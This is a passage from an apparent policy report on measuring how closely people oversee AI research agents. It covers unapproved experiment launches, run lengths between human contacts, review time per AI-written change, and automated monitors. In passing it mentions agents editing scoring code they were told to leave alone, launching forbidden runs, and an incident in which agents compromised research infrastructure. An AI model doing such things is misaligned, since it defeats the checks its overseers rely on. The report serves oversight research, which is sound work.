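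The permission list may also be unenforced. AI Engineer gives the example of Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a model's training code and keeps the changes that help. The instructions forbid the agent to change the code that scores the results, but preventing it from doing so would take access controls. Similarly, an agent with a working scheduler account can launch a run that the permission list forbids. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to describe every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people.

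They also propose measuring how much computing power agents may allocate to experiments at their own discretion. Comparing this allowance with the launch share shows how much of it is unused. If agents at the lab in the example may use 50,000 GPU-hours a week without asking and have used 9,000, their unapproved computing could grow more than fivefold before anyone had to make a new decision.

The limit has to apply to groups of agents as well as to each one. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. If each agent were allowed only 10 GPU-hours, together they could pool 300,000 GPU-hours.

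A generous permission list may be justified if the agents have become more reliable. But a company that relaxes its rules for that reason should be able to produce evidence of the improvement, as the developers of PegasusAI Studio intend to do before they allow unattended resubmission.

### What companies have published

No AI company appears to have published the share of its experiments that agents launch without human sign-off. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which reported in September 2026 that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen during the year and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company cautions that its available computing power has also grown significantly since 2025. More computing power lets both people and agents run more experiments,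 so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from agents.

The OpenAI figure shows even less about approval. Suppose a researcher who approves all her experiments goes from 10 a week to 20. She may approve all 20, or she may still approve only 10 while agents launch the rest without approval, which raises the unapproved share from zero to 50 per cent. The figure would be the same in both cases. It suggests, though, that approving every experiment has become more work.

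OpenAI also found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions could come at any point in a task, so they can't be used to count launch approvals. OpenAI says that people decide whether to scale up a system. This is consistent with a lab like the one in the example, where agents launch most of the small runs alone and people approve the large ones, but OpenAI has not released the numbers that would confirm it.

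Anthropic publishes the share of its merged code that Claude wrote, which was more than 80 per cent in May 2026. This doesn't measure how many experiments launch without human approval, because an agent can write all the code for an experiment and still wait for a person to launch it. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. This is more relevant to who decides what to run, but it is only one project, and the share across the company could be very different.

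It is also unclear which launches will always need human approval. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering whether to require human review and approval of certain decisions as agents take on more of its research, but has not yet said which ones.

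## Measuring how long agents run between human contacts

The second of the three measures is how long an agent works without human contact. Approving a launch takes a moment, but the work that follows can last for hours. In the near-duplicate filter example, the agent worked alone from 09:15 to 18:20 and spoiled the comparison when it relaunched two crashed runs.

### Clock time, actions and tokens

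An unsupervised run begins when an agent starts work after a human contact. It ends when the agent stops or a person makes contact again, whichever comes first. A company can measure it by clock time, by actions (commands, file edits, job launches and other uses of a tool), or by tokens, the fragments of words in which a model writes. The three can rank the same runs differently, as in these invented examples:

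| What the agent does | Clock time | Actions | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches a training job overnight | 10 hours | 60 | 20,000 |
| Rewrites the code that loads data | 40 minutes | 300 | 400,000 |
| Works out why a result looks odd | 40 minutes | 15 | 400,000 |

A fault has the most time to do damage in the overnight run. The rewrite leaves the most changes to check, and the last two runs leave the most text to read when following the agent's reasoning. It makes sense to log all three figures, since an agent's software can record them automatically.

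Measures of how long agents run between human contacts don't show how much the agents achieved. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) compared several models as agents. DeepSeek V4 had the longest sessions, with a median of 29 minutes, and wrote the most reasoning, but it raised the success rate by only 6 points. GPT-6 Sol raised it by 20 points in three-minute sessions, with about a twentieth of the reasoning.

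Touchpoint spacing is the time from one human contact to the next, including the agent's idle time. If a researcher last contacted her agent at 09:15 on Monday and read its summary at 09:00 on Tuesday, the spacing was 23 hours and 45 minutes, even if the agent's run lasted only nine hours and five minutes. Run length better indicates how much work accumulated unseen, while spacing better indicates how long a mistake could go unnoticed.

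### What ends a run

Much of the public evidence on how long agents run comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how customers and employees use Claude Code. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted it.

A company should record how each run ended, because different endings mean different things for oversight. If the agent finished, nobody exercised any control unless a person then checked the result. If the agent stopped to ask a question, it handed a decision back to a person. If a person interrupted the agent, somebody was paying attention. Two teams could have the same median run of ten minutes, one because its agents ask good questions and the other because its staff keep having to stop them.

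Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. When Claude stopped itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Only 11 per cent of these stops were requests for approval before an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent of interruptions, the reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

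Some runs are short because of a time limit or because the agent stops early, and their length is not evidence of close supervision. The robotics study capped sessions at two hours, and Claude Platform Docs' *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for users whose agent ends its turn before the work is done.

A company that adopts Anthropic's definition has to decide whether a permission prompt ends a turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. If those approvals don't end a turn, a ten-minute turn could include 20 of them, and the agent might never run longer than a minute without human contact. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as the activity between two human inputs, which is better for measuring oversight.

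Inspection is the hardest kind of contact to log. A researcher who watches an agent's screen for an hour without typing leaves no message, so the run looks unsupervised in the log. The company could record when someone opens a session, but an open session doesn't prove that anyone is reading it.

### Parallel agents and faster models

Suppose an agent works alone on a task for four hours between human contacts. A month later, it gets the same task and splits the work among four subagents (agents that it starts and directs), which finish in an hour. The run now takes three-quarters less time but still contains four agent-hours of work. Measuring only elapsed time would therefore make it look as if supervision had become closer.

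Subagents are already common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If its researchers had each spent the whole workday watching one agent, they would have seen less than a third of that work live.

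Companies should report both agent-hours and elapsed time between human contacts. In teams where people talk only to a lead agent, a message to the lead should count as ending a subagent's run only if the person also saw or changed what that subagent was doing.

Faster models also shorten the clock time of a run. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models write up to 30 per cent faster than their predecessors, and an optional fast mode makes writing up to 2.5 times as fast. If an agent spends 50 minutes of an hour-long run writing and 10 minutes waiting for tests, fast mode could cut the writing to 20 minutes and the whole run to 30, with exactly the same actions and tokens. The shorter run looks safer, but a person has half as long to notice a problem and step in.

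### One long run among many short ones

Suppose a team's agents complete ten runs in a day. Nine last 10 minutes and one lasts 910 minutes, a little over 15 hours. The median is 10 minutes and the mean is 100. Neither figure describes the conditions under which most of the work took place, because 910 of the 1,000 minutes of agent work belong to the long run. A minute of work picked at random has a 91 per cent chance of falling in that run and a 9 per cent chance of falling in a short one:

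0.91 × 910 + 0.09 × 10 = 829 minutes

The time-weighted mean counts each run in proportion to its length. It equals the sum of the squared run lengths divided by the sum of the run lengths. For someone worried about unsupervised work, it is more useful than the ordinary mean, which counts every run equally, because it gives the average length of the run in progress at a randomly chosen moment of work.

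Percentiles are useful but can miss the long run altogether. In this example, the 90th percentile, the length that 90 per cent of runs do not exceed, is still 10 minutes. Two changes to the example show that the time-weighted mean also has weaknesses. The first adds 90 more ten-minute runs. The second keeps the original work, but someone types "continue" once an hour during the long run without reading anything.

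| | Original | 90 more short runs | "Continue" every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 10 | 100 | 25 |
| Median, minutes | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 90th percentile, minutes | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Mean, minutes | 100 | 19 | 40 |
| Time-weighted mean, minutes | 829 | 441 | 55 |
| Work in runs longer than an hour, minutes | 910 | 910 | 0 |

The extra short runs nearly halve the time-weighted mean, even though the agents do as much long unsupervised work as before. The figure in the bottom row stays at 910 minutes, as it should. A company should therefore publish the median, the 90th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the time-weighted mean, and the total hours of work in runs longer than a fixed length, such as eight hours.

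No statistic can correct the last column, because the log contains a human message every hour. The company would have to record what the person did at each contact and report a second set of figures that counts only contacts in which someone opened the work or changed its direction.

The figures also need to include runs that are still going when the reporting period closes, at their length so far. If a weekly report covers only completed runs, a run that starts on Friday and ends the following Wednesday is missing from the first week's report, when a reader might have wanted to ask about it.

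### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Anthropic attributes this stability to the steady arrival of new users as the product grows, because new users tend to give the agent less freedom.

The longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models alone had caused it, turn length should have jumped at each release, so Anthropic suspects that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks.

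After mid-January the figure fell to about 42 minutes. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people back from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to narrower work tasks. The newsletter Latent Space noted a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The dip is an example of the problem in the table above, because new users can lower a percentile even when the original users don't change their behavior.

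People used full auto-approve more often as they gained experience with the agent, from roughly 20 per cent of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the increase in auto-approve may come from people changing a default they dislike.

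Baumann and colleagues offer a partial check on these results from outside the company:

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues (Claude Code sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% to 9%, rising with experience | 4.5% |
| How often the agent asks for clarification | More often than people interrupt | About 3% of turns |

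Both studies found that most turns are short and a few last close to an hour. Anthropic found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Baumann and colleagues found fewer questions than interruptions. The developers in the second study were early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so they may work differently from Anthropic's customers, but the conflicting results are a reason not to count on agents to stop when they are unsure.

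Neither study covers the runs most relevant to this report, because both describe general programming and Anthropic's figures for turn length come only from interactive sessions with a person. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which studied about 400,000 interactive sessions, acknowledges that the non-interactive use it excludes makes up a substantial share of activity. Agents that start on a schedule or work through the night probably run for longer.

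*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) compared 200,000 transcripts of employees' Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. The longest chain of tool calls without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 calls to 21.2, while the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The autonomy study found that from August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic employees fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

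The time between contacts depends on session length as well as the number of interventions per session. If a session with 5.4 interventions lasted two hours, people stepped in about every 22 minutes. If sessions had shrunk to one hour by December, 3.3 interventions would mean one about every 18 minutes, which is closer supervision. The rise in consecutive tool calls makes a shift to closer supervision less likely for the earlier period, but the company would need to publish session lengths to settle the question for the later one.

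### How often people step in at OpenAI

OpenAI's September finding was that people intervened at least once in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This describes how much help agents needed, rather than how long they ran between interventions. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would take, so an agent might finish one in 40 minutes. A single intervention halfway through would then split the work into two 20-minute runs. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

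Agents have since needed less help. According to OpenAI's November update, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in March and 46 per cent by October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

These shares have a different denominator from the September finding because they cover all attempted tasks, including failures. Suppose agents attempt 100 long tasks, complete 35 alone, complete 30 with help and fail at 35. People intervened in 30 of the 65 successes, or 46 per cent. The 35 per cent figure does not mean that people stepped in on the other 65 tasks.

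An agent may also have run "without intervention" either because a researcher followed its work closely and found nothing to correct, or because the researcher wasn't watching. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that agents can now finish more work alone, but a company would need its inspection records to find out how much of that work anyone watched.

The mix of tasks also affects run length. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Monitoring can last as long as the training job. If a lab gives agents more monitoring, their runs will take longer even if they make no more decisions than before.

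### Runs that last more than a day

The longest recent runs are far longer than any in the Claude Code figures. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They worked for 28.7 hours without steering from a researcher. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, who shared notes and claimed tasks through a database.

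Anthropic's earlier proof of the same theorem had taken 11 days, with a researcher directing dozens of agents. The new team took about a ninth of the time and wrote a third as many tokens. The second project was much more independent than the first, although its shorter duration makes it look smaller. If all 1,000 agents were busy throughout, they did 28,700 agent-hours of work, or nearly 3,600 eight-hour days, between one human instruction and the next.

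During that work, a classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, another monitor reviewed the actions afterwards, and software tested each piece of the proof. The agents had no internet access. This kind of mathematics also suits long runs unusually well because a program can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that a comparison between two training runs was fair.

During the experiment, the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained. Mistakenly counting each reminder as a human contact would split the run into 20 pieces averaging 86 minutes. This mistake is even easier to make with the agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which ran for tens of hours. Whenever an agent ended its turn, a program asked it to keep going, and the program also reset the session every hour. These messages reached the agent as user messages, so a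 log needs a field that records whether a person or a program sent each one.

Runs can be even longer when agents spend much of their time waiting for training jobs. The University College Dublin project took about ten weeks and involved nine human interventions, the first at the start and the last at the end. The eight gaps averaged almost nine days, although people may have looked at the work in between without intervening.

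### Run length and METR's time horizon

News reports often describe agents as able to work for a certain number of hours. Many of these figures come from METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of tasks. METR paid programmers to do a set of tasks, timed them, and then tested AI models on the same tasks (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

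For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours. A fast agent might need only 30 minutes for such a task, so the estimate is not a measure of how long the model ran. Conversely, the agent in the filter example ran for over nine hours, but much of that was waiting for training runs, and a person might have needed only two or three hours of work to do the same job.

The time horizon also doesn't measure how people supervise agents at work. METR tests models without human help on self-contained tasks, where mistakes have no real consequences. A lab could use a model with a 12-hour horizon and have someone check it every ten minutes, or leave a much weaker model alone all weekend.

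In its autonomy study, Anthropic compared METR's estimate of the longest tasks Claude Opus 4.5 could handle, nearly five hours of human work, with how long the agent's turns lasted. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the figures were not directly comparable, but took them as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison supports that view only weakly, since a model may well do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. The smooth rise in turn length is better evidence, because it suggests that users were giving the agent more freedom between releases, when the model had not changed.

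Time horizons have also become less precise. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Run length doesn't have this problem, because a company can time a run however capable the agent is.

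### Whether longer runs weaken oversight

Long runs are a concern because nobody can object between contacts, later steps build on earlier mistakes, and the person who returns has more to read. If the researcher in the filter example had checked at 13:30, she could have stopped the two faulty relaunches after half an hour. By Tuesday the fault had spread to the results, the summary, the chart and the pull request.

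Anthropic argues that oversight depends less on approving every action than on "being in a position to intervene when it matters". It advises governments against requiring approval of each step, because it expects this to cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Frequent requests also interrupt people's work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. If a researcher runs four agents and each requests approval once an hour, recovering from the interruptions could take up the whole hour. Most people in that position would soon start approving requests without reading them.

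Longer runs can also be a sign of better direction, since a precise request leaves less to correct along the way. In Anthropic's study of expertise, the agent took about 12 actions after a prompt from an expert, compared with 5 after one from a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often.

The evidence that experienced users are watching is weaker. They interrupt 9 per cent of turns, but only about a third of all interruptions supply context or corrections. If that proportion holds for experienced users, they supply context or corrections mid-run in roughly 3 turns out of 100. Counting interruptions also misses the problems that nobody caught. Baumann and colleagues found that developers pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, and about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Commits written almost entirely by the agent still introduced 3.8 times as many security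 vulnerabilities per line as commits written by people. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent pushback evidently did not prevent these vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's reply also assumes that a person can act quickly enough. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that today's institutions assume oversight at human speed is sufficient. If an engineer takes ten minutes to open the logs of a 1,000-agent team and understand an alert, the agents may do another 167 agent-hours of work in the meantime. OpenAI was able to shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, but being able to intervene gives little protection if the discovery comes late.

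The reply is right about approvals, but a company that relies on it also needs to measure how long it takes to notice a problem during a run and how long it takes to stop the agent. Suppose that during a 12-hour run, a monitor flags any departure from the plan within 5 minutes and an on-call engineer responds within another 15. A fault can then continue for about 20 minutes. In a two-hour run with no monitor, a fault can continue for the full two hours, or indefinitely if the person who returns reads only the summary. The longer run therefore has better oversight, provided that the monitor recognises the fault.

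A company can test how quickly staff stop a faulty agent by planting a harmless fault in a long run and timing the response, both during the day and at night. If staff stop the agent within 20 minutes on a Tuesday afternoon but take nine hours on a Saturday night, a 12-hour run is acceptable on a weekday only if it ends before everyone goes home.

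## Measuring human review time per AI-produced change

When an agent's run ends, its work often reaches a person as a proposed change to the codebase. The third measure is how much time people spend reviewing each change. "Review time" can mean several quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

### Coverage, minutes and delay

Review coverage is the share of changes that at least one person reviewed before merging. Active review time is the minutes people spent reading a change, running it or checking its tests. Approval delay is the time from opening a pull request to approving it, including nights, weekends and time in a queue.

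In the near-duplicate filter example, the agent opened its pull request at 18:20 on Monday. Suppose the researcher approved it at 09:20 on Tuesday, after six minutes of reading. Coverage would be one change out of one, active review time would be six minutes, and approval delay would be 15 hours.

A human-review ratio divides the amount of human review by the number of AI-produced changes in the same period. It measures coverage if review is counted in changes read, and review time per change if it is counted in minutes. The delay before a change is approved can't substitute for minutes of review, because the change may spend most of that time waiting.

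Meta (2022) described tracking two of these quantities separately. "Time In Review" was how long a change waited for a reviewer to act, and "Eyeball Time" was how long reviewers spent looking at it. The company wanted to shorten the wait, and it watched Eyeball Time because a fall would suggest that people were approving changes without reading them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reported a single measure, "diff review wall time", that covers both waiting and reviewing. It was 35 per cent lower for changes that went through an automated reviewer than for those that people reviewed. A shorter wait could account for all of that difference, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent reading.

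### How different practices produce the same mean

Suppose a lab's agents produce 500 changes a day and people spend 12 minutes on each. That takes 100 reviewer-hours. A year later the agents produce 5,000 changes a day, and the lab has increased its reviewing to 120 hours, or 7,200 minutes. The mean is now 1.44 minutes per change, but a reader can't tell from the mean how the reviewers spent their time, because it is a product of two figures:

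mean minutes per change = coverage × mean minutes per reviewed change

| What reviewers do | Coverage | Minutes per reviewed change | Mean minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim every change | 100% | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Leave two thirds unread | 33% | 4.3 | 1.44 |
| Keep to 12 minutes each | 12% | 12 | 1.44 |

Which practice catches the most faults depends on how many more faults reviewers find with extra time and on which changes they choose to read. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 changes contain a serious fault, and a reviewer would catch it 10 per cent of the time in 1.44 minutes, 30 per cent in 4.3 minutes and 60 per cent in 12 minutes. If reviewers pick changes at random, the three practices catch about 10, 10 and 7 faults. If the lab can pick 600 changes that contain half of the faults, its 12-minute reviews catch 30. The detection rates are invented, but the example shows why a company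 should publish coverage and the spread of minutes per reviewed change as well as the mean.

Approval delay would be a misleading measure of review time here. If two thirds of the changes merge unread within a minute of opening, the median delay is under a minute, no matter how long the others take to be approved.

### Collecting the figures

| Method | Most useful for | Main errors | Privacy cost |
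|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps on pull requests | Coverage and delay | Approvals without reading, automated accounts | Low, since the company already has them |
| Activity in the review tool | Minutes on each change | Open pages that nobody is reading, reading done elsewhere | Moderate |
| Screen-based time tracking | Total hours of review in any program | Wrongly classified activity, thinking away from the screen | High |
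| Detailed checks on a sample | How people reviewed particular changes | Small numbers, people who behave differently when watched | Moderate, for a few people |
| Surveys | Habits and reasons | Poor memory, flattering answers | Low |

A company has to exclude automated accounts before it can use timestamps to measure review time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that bots produced about 38 per cent of the review records at one software company and about half of the comments. The researchers therefore timed reviews from the first response by a person other than the author. Counting a bot that replies within seconds would have made the wait for a reviewer seem just as short.

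To turn activity in the review tool into minutes, the company has to decide how long a page can sit untouched and still count as being read. A two-minute limit would count only two minutes for a reviewer who thinks for five without moving the mouse, but having no limit would count lunch breaks as review time. A reviewer who downloads the change and runs it may also seem idle, even though this can be the most careful kind of checking.

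Screen-based tracking covers that work too. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into categories, including reviewing AI-generated outputs. They would report the mean and median share of time in each category. Only the mean can be converted into total reviewer-hours. If 60 researchers spend an average of a quarter of an eight-hour day on review, the total is 120 hours. But the category also includes time spent reviewing analyses and summaries, so dividing all 120 hours by the number of code changes would overstate the time per change. Chan and colleagues also note that such software can't detect mental effort.

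Employees would probably have privacy concerns, because software that reads the whole screen also reads private messages, and a manager who could see each person's minutes might use them to rank staff. Reviewers who expected to be ranked would have a reason to leave pages open to inflate their recorded time. A company could reduce both problems by classifying activity on the employee's own machine, keeping only the category and duration, and reporting results by team. It could also run the software for a few weeks a year instead of continuously.

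Sampling takes less work and is less intrusive. If people reviewed a third of the lab's 5,000 changes, the reviewed share in a random sample of 200 would fall between about 27 and 40 per cent, 19 times out of 20. The company could then ask the reviewers of the sampled changes, on the same day, what they had checked.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output per active developer was 2.09 times its level in early 2025. Because the number of developers had also grown, total volume was 3.1 times as high, while the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high.

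Human review coverage fell from 89 to 68 per cent of changes. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. If the volume of changes tripled over the same period, roughly nine times as many went without human review, because the unreviewed share rose from 11 to 32 per cent. The number that received a written comment would also have risen, by about two thirds, so people reviewed more changes than before but a smaller share of the total.

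Delay was a misleading measure of human review at this company too. The study measured the time within which 90 per cent of changes went from first commit to merge. This figure peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more changes merged without a human comment. For changes that did receive one, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge, so the overall fall did not mean that reviewers had caught up.

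The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. In the week after an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were busier. He and colleagues treat these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

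The results are less reassuring for AI research, because people have to notice a fault before they can reverse the change that caused it. Customers complain when a business product breaks, but nobody would have complained about the unfair comparison in the filter example. The study also has no data on active minutes, so an approval without comment could have followed ten minutes of reading or ten seconds.

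### How carefully people read AI-written changes

Public repositories show even less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. Of these, 61 per cent had no recorded review, and AI alone had reviewed most of the rest. People took part in reviewing only about 16 per cent of the total. That figure overstates human scrutiny, because 28 per cent of people's comments were instructions to agents, and the remainder included messages such as "thanks". However, a project's owner can read a change and merge it without leaving a review, which these figures would miss.

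There is only weak evidence that people neglect agents' work in particular. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 31 per cent of the humans'. He and colleagues found no difference in review coverage between AI-written and other changes by the same author in the same month. In open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers covered a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, typically by 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when they weighted every contributor equally. A general shortage of reviewers would explain these results better than a habit of ignoring AI-written code.

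The accounts most like an AI company's agents got much less review. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed less than 30 per cent of those accounts' changes, down from about half in early 2024.

Reviewers of AI-assisted changes in these projects also wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines as reviewers had in early 2024. For other changes, the figure was 46 per cent. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. These figures suggest that reviewers of AI-assisted work wrote about as many comments as before, but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

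Reviewers' accounts of their own care are a poor guide to how carefully they review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 per cent said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 per cent in more complex code, and many said they had read them more thoroughly. But their eye movements, which get shorter when people read line by line,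 stayed the same length, so the extra time did not come with closer reading.

Evidence from inside AI companies is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Whether faster review misses more faults

Reviewers missed many bugs before AI wrote much code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54 per cent of reviews missed bugs in commits that were then approved. The paper lists time pressure and changes that mix unrelated tasks among the causes of poor detection.

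Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed edits. The developers accepted more of the incorrect edits when the code was more complex, and labelling an edit as AI-written made no clear difference. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, though they may have looked longer because they had already noticed something wrong. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-generated reviews neither saved expert reviewers time nor helped them find more of the severe problems.

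None of these studies measured how many faults people catch in AI-written changes at different reading speeds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and excessive trust among reviewers. Without waiting for those studies, a company could plant faults in a sample of changes and give reviewers 2, 5 or 12 minutes per change. It could then replace the invented detection rates above with the rates it measured.

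### Adjusting for size, complexity and novelty

If changes get longer, a reviewer who spends the same number of minutes on each has to read faster. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. A reviewer who spent 12 minutes on each would have gone from reading about three lines a minute to five. At Meta, lines per change rose by 106 per cent in a year and changes per developer by 51 per cent, so the amount of code per developer roughly tripled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period.

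Minutes per line would reveal this, but lines vary in difficulty. Two of the passages in the eye-tracking experiment had five and six lines. The first followed the pattern of the functions around it, while the second had nested conditions and needed more attention. Edits scattered over many files are also harder to review than edits in one place. One measure of scatter, which *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) mentions, is change entropy:

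H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the edited lines that are in file i. A 100-line change to one file scores 0, and a change to 25 lines in each of four files scores 2. The change that halved the batch size in the filter example would have scored 0 and counted as one line, so neither measure would have flagged it for a longer review.

Novelty can matter more than either. Suppose the lab's reviewers still spend 12 minutes on each of 500 difficult changes a day, but its agents now add 4,500 routine updates that get 16 seconds each. The mean is again 1.44 minutes, although the difficult work gets as much review as before. A company should therefore sort changes into a few groups, such as routine updates, ordinary edits and new methods, and report coverage and minutes for each, because dividing by a single difficulty score would hide which group was getting less review.

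### Skill, and review that happens earlier

The engineer who built a data pipeline may review a change to it better in twelve minutes than someone who joined last week could in an hour. To account for this, a company could record how many earlier changes to the same files each reviewer had written or reviewed. If agents write nearly all the changes, that number may fall even if review time stays the same.

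People can also do much of their checking before any code exists. A researcher might spend 40 minutes writing a precise specification with tests and two minutes reviewing the result, while a colleague writes one vague sentence and reviews the result for ten minutes. Measured by review time per change, the colleague looks five times as careful. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown beside the labelled code, and seven of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. Bodkin and colleagues suggest searching transcripts of agents' sessions for evidence of how concrete people's specifications were and how often they inspected the output, but nobody has yet piloted these measures.

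A simple alternative is to record the minutes people spend before an agent starts work, while it works and after it finishes as three separate figures. In the filter example, the record would show up to five minutes on the plan, none during the run, when the agent halved the batch size, and six on the pull request.

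## Counting automated checks next to human review

In the near-duplicate filter example, the record shows zero minutes of human review during the run. The record would be the same even if an AI monitor had examined every command the agent gave. A monitor is a program, often an AI model, that examines what agents do and can stop an action or refer it to a person. As monitors and automated reviewers take over checks that people used to make, a human-review ratio leaves out a growing share of the checking.

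People could not do all of this checking themselves. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools that make agents' work visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. An hour spent improving such a tool could make thousands of checks better, but that hour does not count toward review time per change.

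A company can sort code changes by who reviewed them. For example, of 1,000 changes, people and AI might both review 250, people alone 50, AI alone 600, and nobody 100. Human coverage is then 30 per cent and AI coverage is 85 per cent. The two figures should stay separate, since adding them gives 115 per cent and doesn't show that nobody checked 100 of the changes. Human and AI review times shouldn't be added either, because two seconds of a model's reading is not comparable to two seconds of a person's.

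### What to report about monitors

Most agent actions never become code changes, so a company also needs figures on its automated monitors. This table shows an imaginary lab whose agents take 10 million actions in a week.

| Figure | How to calculate it | The lab's result |
|---|---|---|
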